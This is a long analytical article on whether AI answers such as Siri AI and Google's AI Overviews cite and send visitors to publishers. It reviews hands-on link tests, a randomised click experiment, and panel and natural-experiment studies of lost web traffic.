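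For now, a free site funded by advertising has little reason to opt out of Siri's answers if other sites don't. A subscription publisher has more reason to, because a free answer can replace what it sells. Some publishers also block crawlers to strengthen their position in negotiations over payment. A museum that mainly wants people to know its opening hours should let Siri use its pages, even if nobody taps a link.

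## Hands-on tests of the links in Siri's answers

If a newspaper lets Siri use its pages, it gets a visitor only when the answer links to the newspaper, not to another site with the same story, and the user notices and taps the link. Anyone with a recent iPhone can ask Siri a question and check whether the answer has a link and where it goes, but finding out what other people notice and tap is much harder.

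In June, Apple said only that answers "may include" links, without explaining when or how often, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. Apple was firmer in a press release on 30 November, writing that "responses include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", which let users read more "directly on the publisher's platform". CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026) put this in the future tense, but Apple used the present, so it is fair to compare the statement with how Siri already behaved.

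### Office chairs in the June beta

The most detailed test came before the release. In June, Lara ran eight searches from Massachusetts on the iOS 27 beta, apparently seven separate questions and one follow-up. He chose office products as the topic because he works for Staples, which sells them. He published the results on 20 July.

| What Lara asked | What Siri showed | Web sources |
|---|---|---|
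| Best office chair for tall people | Recommendations with pros and cons | A dozen review and roundup sites |
| Follow-up: 6 ft 5 in, with a $400 budget | Different, cheaper chairs | A changed set of sites |
| Best electric stand-up desk | A comparison table | Yes, but Lara doesn't name them |
| Chair size for someone 6 ft 5 in | A breakdown of dimensions | Buying guides for tall people |
| How to adjust a chair's seat depth | A written answer | Instructional guides only |
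| Standing desks at Staples | A written answer | Pages owned by the retailer and a couple of independent roundups |
| Staples office chairs | A map card for the nearest shop | None |
| Where to buy office supplies nearby | A map card for the nearest shop | None |

All six written answers came with a Sources panel, which lists web pages behind the answer. For the first question, Siri recommended chairs from Herman Miller and Steelcase but cited Forbes and small sites such as tallchairadvisor.com rather than either company's product pages. Lara considers this gap between the brands Siri recommends and the pages it cites his most important finding. The gap is less surprising than he suggests, because a question about the best chair calls for a comparison, and an ordinary search would probably favour reviews too.

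The result is mildly encouraging for a review site, but being one of twelve listed sources may bring few visits. If five in every 100 people who got this answer opened one source each, the twelve sites would share five visits. The list can also change before anyone opens it. When Lara gave his height and budget, Siri replaced the chairs and some or all of the sites, so a publisher whose review contributed to the first answer could be missing from the second.

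The two map cards had a Yelp rating and buttons for calling the shop and getting directions, but no web sources. The woman looking for coffee in Leeds might therefore get a card instead of a written recommendation, with no link to the local newspaper's list of favourites. Siri doesn't always answer questions about places with a card, though. In the University of Georgia's *Siri AI Hands On*, a reviewer who tried the assistant in June asked for a beach walk with a view of the sunrise near the Golden Gate Bridge, and Siri recommended two areas in words.

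Lara also writes that Siri reads its sources and cites some of them, but he could see only the ones it cited. Siri may have used other pages without listing them, or listed pages that contributed very little. The panel is therefore good evidence of which sites can get a visit, but weaker evidence of whose work went into the answer.

Other people who tried the June beta also found links, but mentioned them only in passing. In iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, the reviewer asked easy general-knowledge questions, about topics such as accounting principles and cameos in 1990s sitcoms, and got accurate answers with source links. A Cult of Mac writer using the first developer beta had spent several minutes on Google failing to find an episode of the podcast *Connected* with a lot of numbers in its title. Siri found it at once and linked to both Apple Podcasts and the website of Relay FM, which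 publishes the show. Siri may have offered Relay FM a visit that Google had not delivered, although users could choose Apple's own podcast service instead.

### News questions on 30 November

Siri's links were much worse when a journalist asked about the news. Scire (2026) tested Siri for *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, an article in Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. On the day Apple announced those payments, she asked three questions, about that Monday's news, the weekend's news and news from around Boston. She doesn't say which version of iOS 27 she used. She thought the answers themselves were reasonably good.

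For Monday, Siri named five stories:

- the end of the 2026 hurricane season
- Amazon's re:Invent conference
- a breakdown in talks on a unity government in Israel
- a White House statement on export controls for Nvidia
- reports that Kim Jong Un would visit China

Siri linked to only two sources. One was an article from USA Today Co., but the link went to a copy on Yahoo News. The other was a roundup on a site called DailyAI.

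Siri gave no link for any of its top three stories from the weekend, which were the seizure of a bank, Iranian threats to American data centres and a shift to the right in Spanish politics. The only two links in that answer were for lesser items, and led to a South African site's report about a United Nations conference and to a press release about supply chains. For Boston, Siri linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations.

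In the first two answers, Siri named eight top stories, at least six of which had no link of their own. All three of Scire's answers contained some links, as did Lara's six written answers, so all nine fit Apple's statement if it means only that a response has links in it. But Apple says that the links are to the sources used for the answer. Siri almost certainly got the bank seizure from a recent web page, since its model could hardly have learned about such a recent event in training, and it gave the user no way to find that page. The answer to Scire's weekend question is therefore a clear exception to Apple's statement, at least as most readers would understand it.

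The Yahoo link is a different kind of exception. USA Today Co. is one of the publishers Apple has agreed to pay, but a reader who tapped the link would have landed on Yahoo's platform. Yahoo may share some of the advertising money with USA Today Co., but the publisher would lose the chance to show that reader its other stories or sell them a subscription.

The homepage links are harder to judge. Siri may have taken the Boston headlines from those front pages, in which case the links were accurate citations. Someone who asks for general local news might be happy with a front page. But a reader who wants more on one story has to find it among dozens of others, and it may be gone by evening. The three organisations would still get visits, though probably fewer than from links to the stories themselves. The supply-chain press release, by contrast, was the original source for its item, even though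 no journalist had reported it.

The two tests suggest that Siri cites its sources better for shopping than for news, but they are hard to compare because Lara and Scire checked different things. Lara looked at the sources for each answer as a whole and didn't trace every recommended chair to a page, while Scire checked the news story by story. Scire also tested a later version and asked broad questions that need several unrelated sources.

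In *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, Voorhees recalls noticeable gaps in Siri's coverage of current events when he tested it on a Mac over the summer. He expects the deals with publishers to help fill them. Scire ran her test on the day of the announcement, when Apple may not yet have added much of the new material, so it can't show whether the deals will also improve the links. Her three questions would be worth asking again in a few months.

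### Links that users may not notice

Siri's answers can contain links that the user never sees. Viticci (2026) describes "Sources" popups in the Siri app in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, a July column for the Apple news site MacStories. If the links are inside a popup, a user needs at least two taps to visit a page. Some of the popups he opened were empty. In the example he shows, the missing sources were his own emails, so the fault may have affected web pages less often. He was using a beta, and Apple may well have fixed the fault by September.

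Spoken questions make links easier to miss. When the reviewer in the University of Georgia article asked about beach walks, Siri answered aloud and showed a short text with the important words in bold. The reviewer had to swipe down to read more about each walk, but considered this better than being given "a couple of website links for me to dig through". It may be worse for publishers, because the old assistant sometimes offered only links. Someone who asks through AirPods with their phone in a bag sees no links at the time, though they could look up the conversation later in the Siri app.

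Every answer Lara got ended with a warning that Siri may make mistakes and that users should verify important details. This gives people a reason to open the sources, though how often they do probably depends more on the question than on the warning. Few people will check who appeared in a sitcom, but someone about to spend $400 on a chair might read a review.

### What happens after a tap

Neither Lara nor Scire says whether a tapped link opened in Safari, the Siri app or the publisher's app. They also don't say whether the website received a referrer.

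Publishers could quite easily test whether Siri passes a referrer or adds a tag to the address when someone taps a link. The owner of the gardening site could ask Siri about yellow peace lily leaves until it linked to her page, tap the link, note the time and then look for her visit in the server log and the analytics software. Her visit would be easy to recognise on a page with few other visitors. Repeating the test on a phone and a Mac would show what Siri did on each device in that version of the software. No published results of such a test had surfaced by early December.

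### How far a few questions can go

Lara and Scire looked at nine written answers between them. These were not a random sample of Siri's answers, because the two testers had professional reasons to choose office chairs and the news, and they used different versions of the software. Even a random sample of nine would leave a lot of doubt. If 28% of Siri's answers had no links, a tester would still get nine in a row with links about one time in 20.

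*Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports a much larger trial from the week of the release, in which the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests. The trial tested what the assistant can do, so its count provides little evidence about sources. As of 5 December, no known test had counted links over a large set of questions.

Such a test would not be difficult to run. With 400 randomly chosen questions, a tester could estimate the share of answers with a link to within about five percentage points. The tester should also record where each link leads and whether the user has to open a panel to see it. Because Siri is inconsistent, the tester should ask each question several times, both typed and spoken. When Viticci typed a request for Phoebe Bridgers' latest single, Siri gave him a two-year-old EP, but it answered correctly when he asked aloud.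 Choosing the questions would be harder, since only Apple knows what people ask Siri. A test with too many news questions could make the links look worse than they are for most users.

For a single publisher, Lara suggests a simpler test: asking Siri the same set of questions on a schedule and recording whether it recommends or cites the publisher's site. This would show whether the publisher's pages were gaining or losing links for those questions, even if people generally ask Siri very different ones.

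None of these tests would show how many visitors the links bring. Suppose Siri uses a local newspaper's report in 1,000 answers. Of these, 900 contain some link, but only 300 link to the newspaper. Users notice that link in 100 answers and tap it in five. A careful tester could estimate how many answers contain a link, and how many link to the newspaper, by asking Siri questions. Estimating how often ordinary users notice and tap the link would take Apple's records or an observational study of people using Siri. People seldom tap the links in Google's AI summaries, but nobody has published how often they tap Siri's.

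## A randomised experiment on Google's AI answers

Nobody outside Apple knows how many website visits Siri AI has replaced, but Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University have measured this for Google's AI Overviews. In an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, they hid the Overviews from some people, left them in place for others, and counted the clicks. Rijo cited this experiment in his article about Siri.

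### Hiding the Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, Google's results and their clicks. The extension also checked their browsing history, so the researchers could turn away people who hardly used the web or used their computer mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening. The researchers also excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google, since they don't search like ordinary consumers.

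A computer assigned each of the remaining 1,065 people at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google's usual results, including any AI Overviews.
- 374 people had the Overviews hidden. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Few people seem to have noticed that the Overviews were hidden. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in each of the first two groups said they had seen no change to Google or weren't sure. It is therefore unlikely that people clicked more because they knew what the researchers were looking for.

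Agarwal and Sen (2026) had also registered their plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* the day before recruitment began, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. They aimed for about 1,500 participants but estimated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The smaller final sample therefore matters little for the main result, though it makes findings about particular kinds of people or searches less certain.

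### Why the groups had to be random

Google decides which searches get an Overview, and those searches differ from the rest in other ways. Someone who types "BBC News" wants to open a website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only want a number. Comparing the two groups is therefore much easier than running an experiment, but it can't isolate the Overview's effect. For this reason, the Pew panel study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) makes no causal claim from its finding that people clicked a result on 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% of visits without one.

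Random assignment deals with this problem because the groups should contain similar people making similar searches. The extension also recorded when it hid an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could look at only the searches that triggered one and compare people who saw it with people who didn't.

The other searches, about 58% of the total, provided a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often. If the group with hidden Overviews had clicked much more there too, its members might just click more in general, or the extension might have affected them in some other way.

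### What happened to clicks

The April paper covers 70,132 searches by the first two groups. "Clicks" here are unpaid visits to outside websites from anywhere on the results page, including links inside an Overview.

| Average per search | Usual Google | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
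| Clicks on adverts | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks to other Google pages and features | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38%. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside website rose by 18 percentage points, an increase of a third. On searches without an Overview, the differences between the groups were small and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear change in clicks on adverts, so Google seems to have kept the clicks it earns money from.

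Most of the loss came from people who didn't click at all. With Overviews, 28% of searches led to a click, compared with 46% without them. Searches that led to a click averaged almost the same number of clicks in both cases, about 1.4 with Overviews and 1.3 without.

Among people who saw Google as usual, clicks were 40% lower on searches with an Overview than on searches without one. This simple comparison gives nearly the same result as the experiment, where the reduction was 38%. That is somewhat reassuring about studies without random groups, but the two figures could differ more on another set of searches.

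Sen also described a second stage of the experiment in Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. After two weeks, the researchers swapped the first two groups, restoring Overviews for one and hiding them for the other. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, and Sen says that clicks again rose when the Overviews were hidden. This makes it even less likely that one group happened to contain people who click more.

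The researchers revised the paper in June, and the new estimates are slightly larger. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) now reports that Overviews reduce clicks by 39.8% and increase zero-click searches by 34.5%. PPC Land gives the underlying averages as 0.37 clicks with an Overview and 0.62 without, from 68,089 searches.

The revision also tests a common defence of AI Overviews, Google's claim that the clicks websites still get are of higher quality. That could be true if Overviews mainly prevented visits that people would have abandoned after a few seconds, which should have made the average visit longer in the group that saw Overviews. But the researchers found no meaningful difference in time spent on the page, use of the back button, or visits of less than ten seconds with no further activity. Sen told Seufert that they couldn't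 see whether people bought anything, so Google may be measuring a kind of quality that the experiment missed.

### A fall of 38% and a rise of 61%

Showing Overviews reduced clicks by 38%, and hiding them increased clicks by about 61%. Both percentages describe the same gap of 0.23 clicks, between the 0.61 clicks people made without Overviews and the 0.38 they made with them. The gap is 38% of 0.61 and about 61% of 0.38.

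Some coverage confuses the fall in clicks caused by Overviews with the rise from hiding them. Karooya, a marketing blog, gives 39.8% as the rise, but that is the June figure for the fall. The matching rise is about two-thirds. The fall measures how much traffic Overviews have taken from a publisher, and the rise measures how much its present traffic would grow without them.

### The effect on all searches

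Neither percentage applies to Google's traffic as a whole, because most searches in the experiment had no Overview. The effect on all searches can be worked out from the April figures by taking 100 searches, 42 of which trigger an Overview:

- With Overviews shown, the 42 searches produce 16.0 clicks (42 × 0.38) and the other 58 produce 36.5 (58 × 0.63), for a total of 52.5.
- With Overviews hidden, the 42 searches produce 25.6 clicks (42 × 0.61) and the other 58 still produce 36.5, for a total of 62.2 after rounding.

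Overviews therefore remove 9.7 of 62.2 clicks, a fall of a little over 15%.

Two other figures in the April paper are similar. Over all searches, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of 19%. This percentage is higher because the group with hidden Overviews also clicked slightly more on searches that the extension didn't change. Among people who stayed the full two weeks, total clicks per person averaged about 51 with Overviews and 60 without, a fall of 15%.

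The calculation assumes that Overviews don't change how often people search. If their convenience led people to search more, websites might recover some of the lost clicks. People with Overviews made 98 searches on average in two weeks, about five more than people without them. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment found no detectable change, but the estimate is rough and a real change of 10% in either direction could have been missed.

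The total effect also grows as Google shows Overviews more often. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), by Sinan Aral, Haiwen Li and Rui Zuo, found AI answers on 67% of its US test queries in 2025, up from 42% the year before. The researchers chose the queries, so 67% may be too high for ordinary searches. But if Overviews appeared on 67% of searches and had the same effect each time, the total fall would be about 25%.

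An individual site can lose much more or much less than the average. The gardening site could lose close to 38% of its Google visits, because its visitors ask why leaves turn yellow, and that kind of question often triggers an Overview. A newspaper whose readers mostly reach it by typing its name into Google may lose hardly any.

### Where the loss falls

More than 80% of the Overviews in the April data were at the very top of the page, and these accounted for almost all the lost clicks. When the Overview was at the top, people made 0.32 clicks with it and 0.60 without it. When it was lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google may put Overviews lower for questions where people would click anyway, so moving every Overview down the page might not restore all the lost clicks. Finding out would require an experiment that moved them at random.

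The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search without an Overview to 0.12 with one above it. Publishers at the top of Google's results therefore have the most to lose.

The effect also seems to depend on the kind of search. According to PPC Land, informational searches made up 71% of the total in the June revision, and hiding Overviews added an average of 0.26 clicks to each. The researchers found no clear effect on searches by people trying to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had far fewer of these searches to study.

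Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people. They also had a larger effect on people who felt comfortable with AI tools, reducing their clicks by 0.28 per search, compared with 0.15 for everyone else.

### Whether users benefit

At the end of the two weeks, participants with and without Overviews gave almost identical ratings, about four out of five, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. The loss to publishers may be justified if Overviews save people time, but these ratings don't show a clear benefit to users.

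As a possible explanation, Agarwal told Seufert that an Overview at the top of the page catches people's attention and answers their question, but that people are just as happy to open a website when there isn't one. He also warned that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience because people had to look back over two weeks.

Someone who made 98 searches in the two weeks would have seen an Overview on about 41 of them. If each Overview saved ten seconds, the total would be about seven minutes. That is a real benefit across all of Google's users, but few people would remember it when filling in a survey. The researchers' plan listed time spent on the search page as a main outcome, which might have shown such a saving, but the April paper gives no result for it.

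In another experiment, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), participants took an average of 1.6 minutes to complete a task with an AI search tool and 3.4 minutes with a traditional search engine. They made fewer but more complex queries with the AI tool. The technology is three years old and the researchers set the tasks, so the time saving may not apply to everyday searches today.

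By contrast, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which participants had to find a live event they would like to attend. Those who had only an AI chat took longer, were less satisfied with the search, and put a lower value on the event they chose. This may be because people often discover what they want by looking through a list, whereas someone who needs a fact gains little from seeing ten pages that contain it.

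A study described in the UCLA Anderson Review also provides indirect evidence of time saved outside the laboratory. Households that started using ChatGPT, mostly to look for information, then spent more of their online time on leisure. The households chose to use ChatGPT, so something else may explain part of the change.

Agarwal and Sen's survey is good evidence that people don't much miss Overviews when they disappear, but weaker evidence that Overviews are useless. Agarwal and Sen go too far in their revised abstract when they conclude that Overviews divert traffic "without improving the user experience".

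### The group sent to AI Mode

People in the third group got a conversation with Google's AI instead of the usual results. They clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people who saw Google as usual and 0.64 for people whose Overviews were hidden. About 70% of the third group's searches led to no outside website.

Many people assigned to AI Mode didn't stay in the group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that took them back to a plain list of links. The researchers counted 12,507 searches from the group's 295 people, or about 42 each, compared with 91 each in the other two groups. Part of that gap is because they counted each conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained.

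These problems bias the click figure in opposite directions. Counting a conversation as one search makes clicks per search look higher than if each question counted separately. But the people who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI than those who left, and such people seem to click less when they get an AI answer. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the AI Mode result as exploratory, and the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

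The people who stayed also disliked AI Mode. In the June revision, PPC Land reports, they rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people with the usual Google did. Those who left were probably even less satisfied. But the researchers had sent participants to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to open a familiar website. People can value an AI tool much more when they choose when to use it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* found that in March 2026, US adults wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month. The median was only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots highly account for much of that average.

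### From Google to Siri

Siri's effect on publishers depends on how many people tap its links and how many clicks people would have made without it. The experiment gives some help in estimating both.

Siri shows no page of results below its answer, which is the best reason to expect it to send publishers few clicks. Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that links inside Google's AI Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. That is between three and ten clicks per 100 Overviews, depending on whether "all clicks" includes those from searches without an Overview. Most of the other clicks came from ordinary search results.

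But people may use the links in an answer more when there is nothing else to click. In AI Mode, the answer also replaces the list of search results, and people still made 36 clicks per 100 conversations. Siri's rate could plausibly be from a few taps to about 36 per 100 questions. It could be even lower for people who ask through AirPods and never look at a screen.

Publishers also have fewer clicks to lose to Siri because Google's AI Overviews have already reduced them. Searches that trigger an Overview produce about 38 clicks per 100, compared with 61 without one, so if Siri answers those questions instead, publishers can lose only the remaining 38.

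As in the peace lily example, the result also depends on how many questions to Siri replace a search. Suppose 40 out of 100 do, and all 40 searches would have shown an Overview. They would have produced about 15 clicks. If Siri's 100 answers lead to five taps, websites lose ten visits. If they lead to 20, websites gain five. If all 100 questions replaced a search, websites would lose visits in both cases. Nobody has published the share of questions to Siri that replace a search.

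Experience with chatbots suggests that the share is well above zero but may take time to grow. In another study described by the UCLA Anderson Review, people who took up a chatbot kept using search engines much as before for about 20 weeks. Their searches then began to fall, eventually by 21.7%, with a sharp drop in those containing words such as "how" and "why". The researchers think people needed the time to learn which questions a chatbot answers well. Someone who got Siri AI on its release day will have had it for 20 weeks on 1 February 2027, so a publisher that has seen no loss by December may still see one later. But many iPhone owners already know what chatbots can do, and they may change their habits sooner.

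People also have more choice about using Siri than about seeing an Overview, which Google shows to everyone whose search triggers one. They may save Siri for questions with short answers, which would have produced few clicks anyway, and use a browser when they want to read. But the choice isn't always obvious, because the iPhone's search field is used both for ordinary searches and for asking Siri, as iDrop News noted in June. The Executive Brief complained in *Apple’s new Siri wrecks Spotlight* that in the beta, pressing enter started a Siri answer, while web results took several extra taps. If Apple kept that design, some people will get an answer from Siri when they meant to search the web.

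The effect on publishers also depends on what people ask Siri. In June, Lara got written answers to his research questions but map cards when he asked for a nearby shop. If people mostly ask for information, their questions resemble the Google searches where Overviews reduced publishers' traffic most. Publishers had few visits to lose from requests for football scores and directions.

Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop computers, and it isn't clear whether the effect would be larger or smaller on a phone. An Overview fills more of a small screen, which might make people less likely to reach the links below. But in a study reported by The Decoder, phone users scrolled further through Overviews than desktop users (54% compared with 29%). They may have been reading more carefully, or just had to scroll further to see the same text.

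Siri AI therefore probably reduces clicks when it replaces a Google search, perhaps by more than an Overview does. The experiment can't show whether Siri AI reduces publishers' traffic overall, and neither 38% nor 15% is a sensible estimate of Siri AI's effect.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on iPhones by recruiting people who already use Siri AI, paying a random half of them to stop asking it general questions for a month, and recording everyone's website visits with a Safari extension. Comparing the two groups' visits would account for both the questions people would otherwise have searched for and those they would not have looked up. The extension would also record visits from Siri's links, provided they open in Safari, even if Siri passes no referrer. Some people would forget and ask Siri anyway, which would make its effect look smaller. Apple could avoid that problem by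 delaying the assistant for a random group of willing users when it next adds a language or a country.

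## Panel studies and natural experiments

Apple has not delayed Siri AI for a random group of users, so researchers who want to measure its effect on publishers have to use differences that arise in other ways. In a panel study, they record what a group of people do online and compare, for example, searches with and without an AI answer. In a natural experiment, an event they don't control, such as a company's release schedule, exposes some people or websites to AI answers before others.

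Panel studies and natural experiments don't randomly assign people to groups, so researchers have to argue that nothing else explains the difference they find. But these studies can cover far more people and websites, over longer periods, than an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users.

### Pew's browsing panel

For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. The participants visited Google results pages 91,121 times. Pew reran the searches on 10 and 11 April, and about 18% produced an AI Overview.

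| What people did next | With an Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These click rates are much lower than those in the randomised experiment, where half of searches without an Overview led to an outside website. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the results page that Pew loaded in April. Google's results may have changed by then, especially for news, so Pew probably missed some clicks. It also checked only the first three sources in each Overview, which makes the 1% slightly too low. Even so, people clearly rarely used those links when ordinary results appeared below them.

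The gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kinds of search that get an Overview. Pew found Overviews were more common on longer searches, searches that began with a question word, and searches with both a noun and a verb. In worldwide tests in 2025, *The Rise of AI Search* found AI answers on 60% of questions but only 12% of searches for a particular website.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Out of 1,000 searches, 300 are questions, which lead to a click 6% of the time, and the other 700 lead to a click 17% of the time. Google puts an Overview on 150 of the questions and 30 of the other searches, and the Overviews don't affect whether people click. People would still click in 7.8% of searches with an Overview and 15% of searches without one, almost exactly the rates Pew found.

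Pew tested for this by comparing searches of similar length and form and accounting for differences in how often people click. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an Overview, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. That rules out the simplest version of the invented example. But Pew could not control for what people wanted, which can differ greatly between two questions of the same length.

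In the randomised experiment, a simple comparison of searches with and without Overviews gave nearly the same result as random assignment. Overviews therefore probably caused most of the gap Pew found too, though Pew's data alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Wikipedia in different languages

Google released AI Overviews to different countries at different times. It began testing them on some US searches on 22 March 2024, gave them to all US users in May, and added countries including Japan, India, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August. For almost five months, many readers of English Wikipedia could get Overviews while most readers of the Japanese or Hindi editions could not.

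Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare 52,262 English articles with versions of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

Effect = (English after − English before) − (other languages after − other languages before)

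The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a summer lull or a film that makes people everywhere look up the same actor. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Overviews, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they usually check whether the groups changed in the same way before Overviews.

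In the first version of the paper, from February, the researchers estimated that Overviews had reduced visits to the English articles by about 15%. The loss varied by subject:

- 19.6% for culture
- 16.6% for geography
- 9.9% for history and society
- 7.4% for science, technology, engineering and mathematics

A sentence or two may be enough to learn an actor's age, but not to understand a proof. The estimate stayed close to 15% when the researchers used weekly totals, and rose slightly when they left out Google's test period.

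The estimate fell to 3.5%, however, when the researchers compared percentage changes instead of numbers of views. On average, English articles went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242 views or 17%. Articles in the other four languages went from about 153 to 133, a loss of only 20 views, but that was 14% of their traffic. Comparing numbers of views therefore attributes nearly all of the English loss to Overviews, while comparing percentages attributes very little of it to them.

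The researchers preferred numbers of views partly because a publisher's income depends on them. That is a good reason to report the loss in views, but not to assume that a large and a small edition would have lost the same number without Overviews. A summer lull is more likely to reduce both editions' views by a similar percentage.

The paper's October revision uses percentage changes and measures only visits that come directly from search engines. Its data run through the end of 2024 and cover about 500,000 English articles matched with German or French versions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan now estimate that English Wikipedia's search visits fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. These figures replace the earlier 15% estimate, which other researchers still cite. The differences by subject came from the older method and are probably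 also too large, though articles on culture may still have lost more visits than those on science.

Wikipedia publishes no count for an article that very few people reach from search in a given month, but the October estimates hardly change whichever number the researchers fill in. They also tested a false arrival date for Overviews, March instead of May, and found no significant effect. But the result depends heavily on the comparison language. Compared with Japanese articles up to July 2024, English search visits fell by 16.5%. The German and French results would also become uncertain if the editions had drifted apart each month after April by more than about 35% to 40% of their largest monthly drift before then.

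A 5% fall in search visits to English Wikipedia is compatible with the much larger effects in the randomised experiment. Many of the site's readers live outside the United States and had no Overviews for much of 2024, and Google showed Overviews on fewer searches then. If only half of the search visits came from people who could get Overviews, a 5% fall overall would mean a 10% fall among those people.

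### More comments on Reddit

AI answers might help some websites by bringing them to people's attention. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, looked for this effect on Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities. They followed 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. The adult communities served as the comparison group because Google lists them in its ordinary results but doesn't use them in AI Overviews.

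After Google extended Overviews to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The gain in comments would be larger if percentage changes were compared instead of changes in number, because comments rose by about 9% in the general communities and fell by about 11% in the adult ones.

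The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around opinions, advice and personal experience as in those that mostly supply facts. An Overview can summarise what people say about living in Paris, but someone thinking of moving there may want to read the whole discussion and ask a question.

These results don't contradict the Wikipedia study, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured comments rather than visits. Most people who read a discussion never add to it, so Reddit could lose readers who wanted a quick fact while gaining a few who wanted to talk. The cause is also uncertain, despite the large amount of data. Adult communities differ from general ones in many ways, and Google could have produced the same pattern by ranking Reddit's general discussions higher in its ordinary results that same year. The researchers found no similar rise in the month after three earlier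 events, including Google's licensing deal with Reddit, but a month is too short to reveal a slow change.

Much of the gain disappeared after Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. In the communities built around experience, the gain fell from about 17 extra comments a day to about five. The researchers suggest that people who can ask the AI follow-up questions have less need to visit a discussion. Siri AI also takes follow-up questions, so forum owners who hope it will bring in new members should expect something closer to the smaller gain.

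### Separating a site's changes from ChatGPT's growth

Some publishers have rewritten their pages, hoping that AI services will link to them more often. If visits then rise, the rewriting may be the cause, or the AI service may just have gained users.

In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) tried to separate the two on the website of their own company, Glasp, which makes a tool for highlighting web pages. In January 2026, Glasp began changing its hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos. It merged duplicates, turned titles into questions, and put a short answer at the top. It also searched its server logs for nonexistent addresses that AI crawlers had requested, and created pages for the most popular ones. It didn't change the rest of the site.

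By May, monthly visits from ChatGPT had grown to 6.1 times their January level on the pages Glasp had changed and 3.5 times on the pages it had not. ChatGPT's growth could therefore account for more than half of the apparent success, and the changed pages grew only about 1.75 times as much as the others.

Even 1.75 may overstate the effect of the rewriting. Before January, the changed pages were already gaining on the rest of the site by about 2.7% a week, and over four months that trend would produce much of the difference. After allowing for the trend, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimate that the changes caused a single jump of 1.82 times. But when they repeated the test with false dates from the second half of 2025, they found similar jumps often enough that chance could explain the real one (p = 0.16), so they fairly call their result suggestive.

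Glasp counted visits with Google Analytics, which could identify many of those from ChatGPT. A publisher that rewrote pages for Siri would probably have to compare total visits from Apple devices, as in the test of nosnippet tags, and a small gain would be much harder to see.

### When ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

The closest precedent for a study of Siri's release is *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), on ChatGPT Search, the feature that lets ChatGPT answer from current web pages. Shi, Gu and Zhu used browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 for a large panel of US households with desktop computers. In these records, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

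The two percentages describe different activities. A session is a whole conversation, and many conversations, such as a request to rewrite an email, don't use the web. Siri's world-knowledge answers always use web pages, so people may tap links in them more often than 5.4% suggests. Sites funded by advertising received a much smaller share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google, which is bad news for many of the publishers most exposed to Siri.

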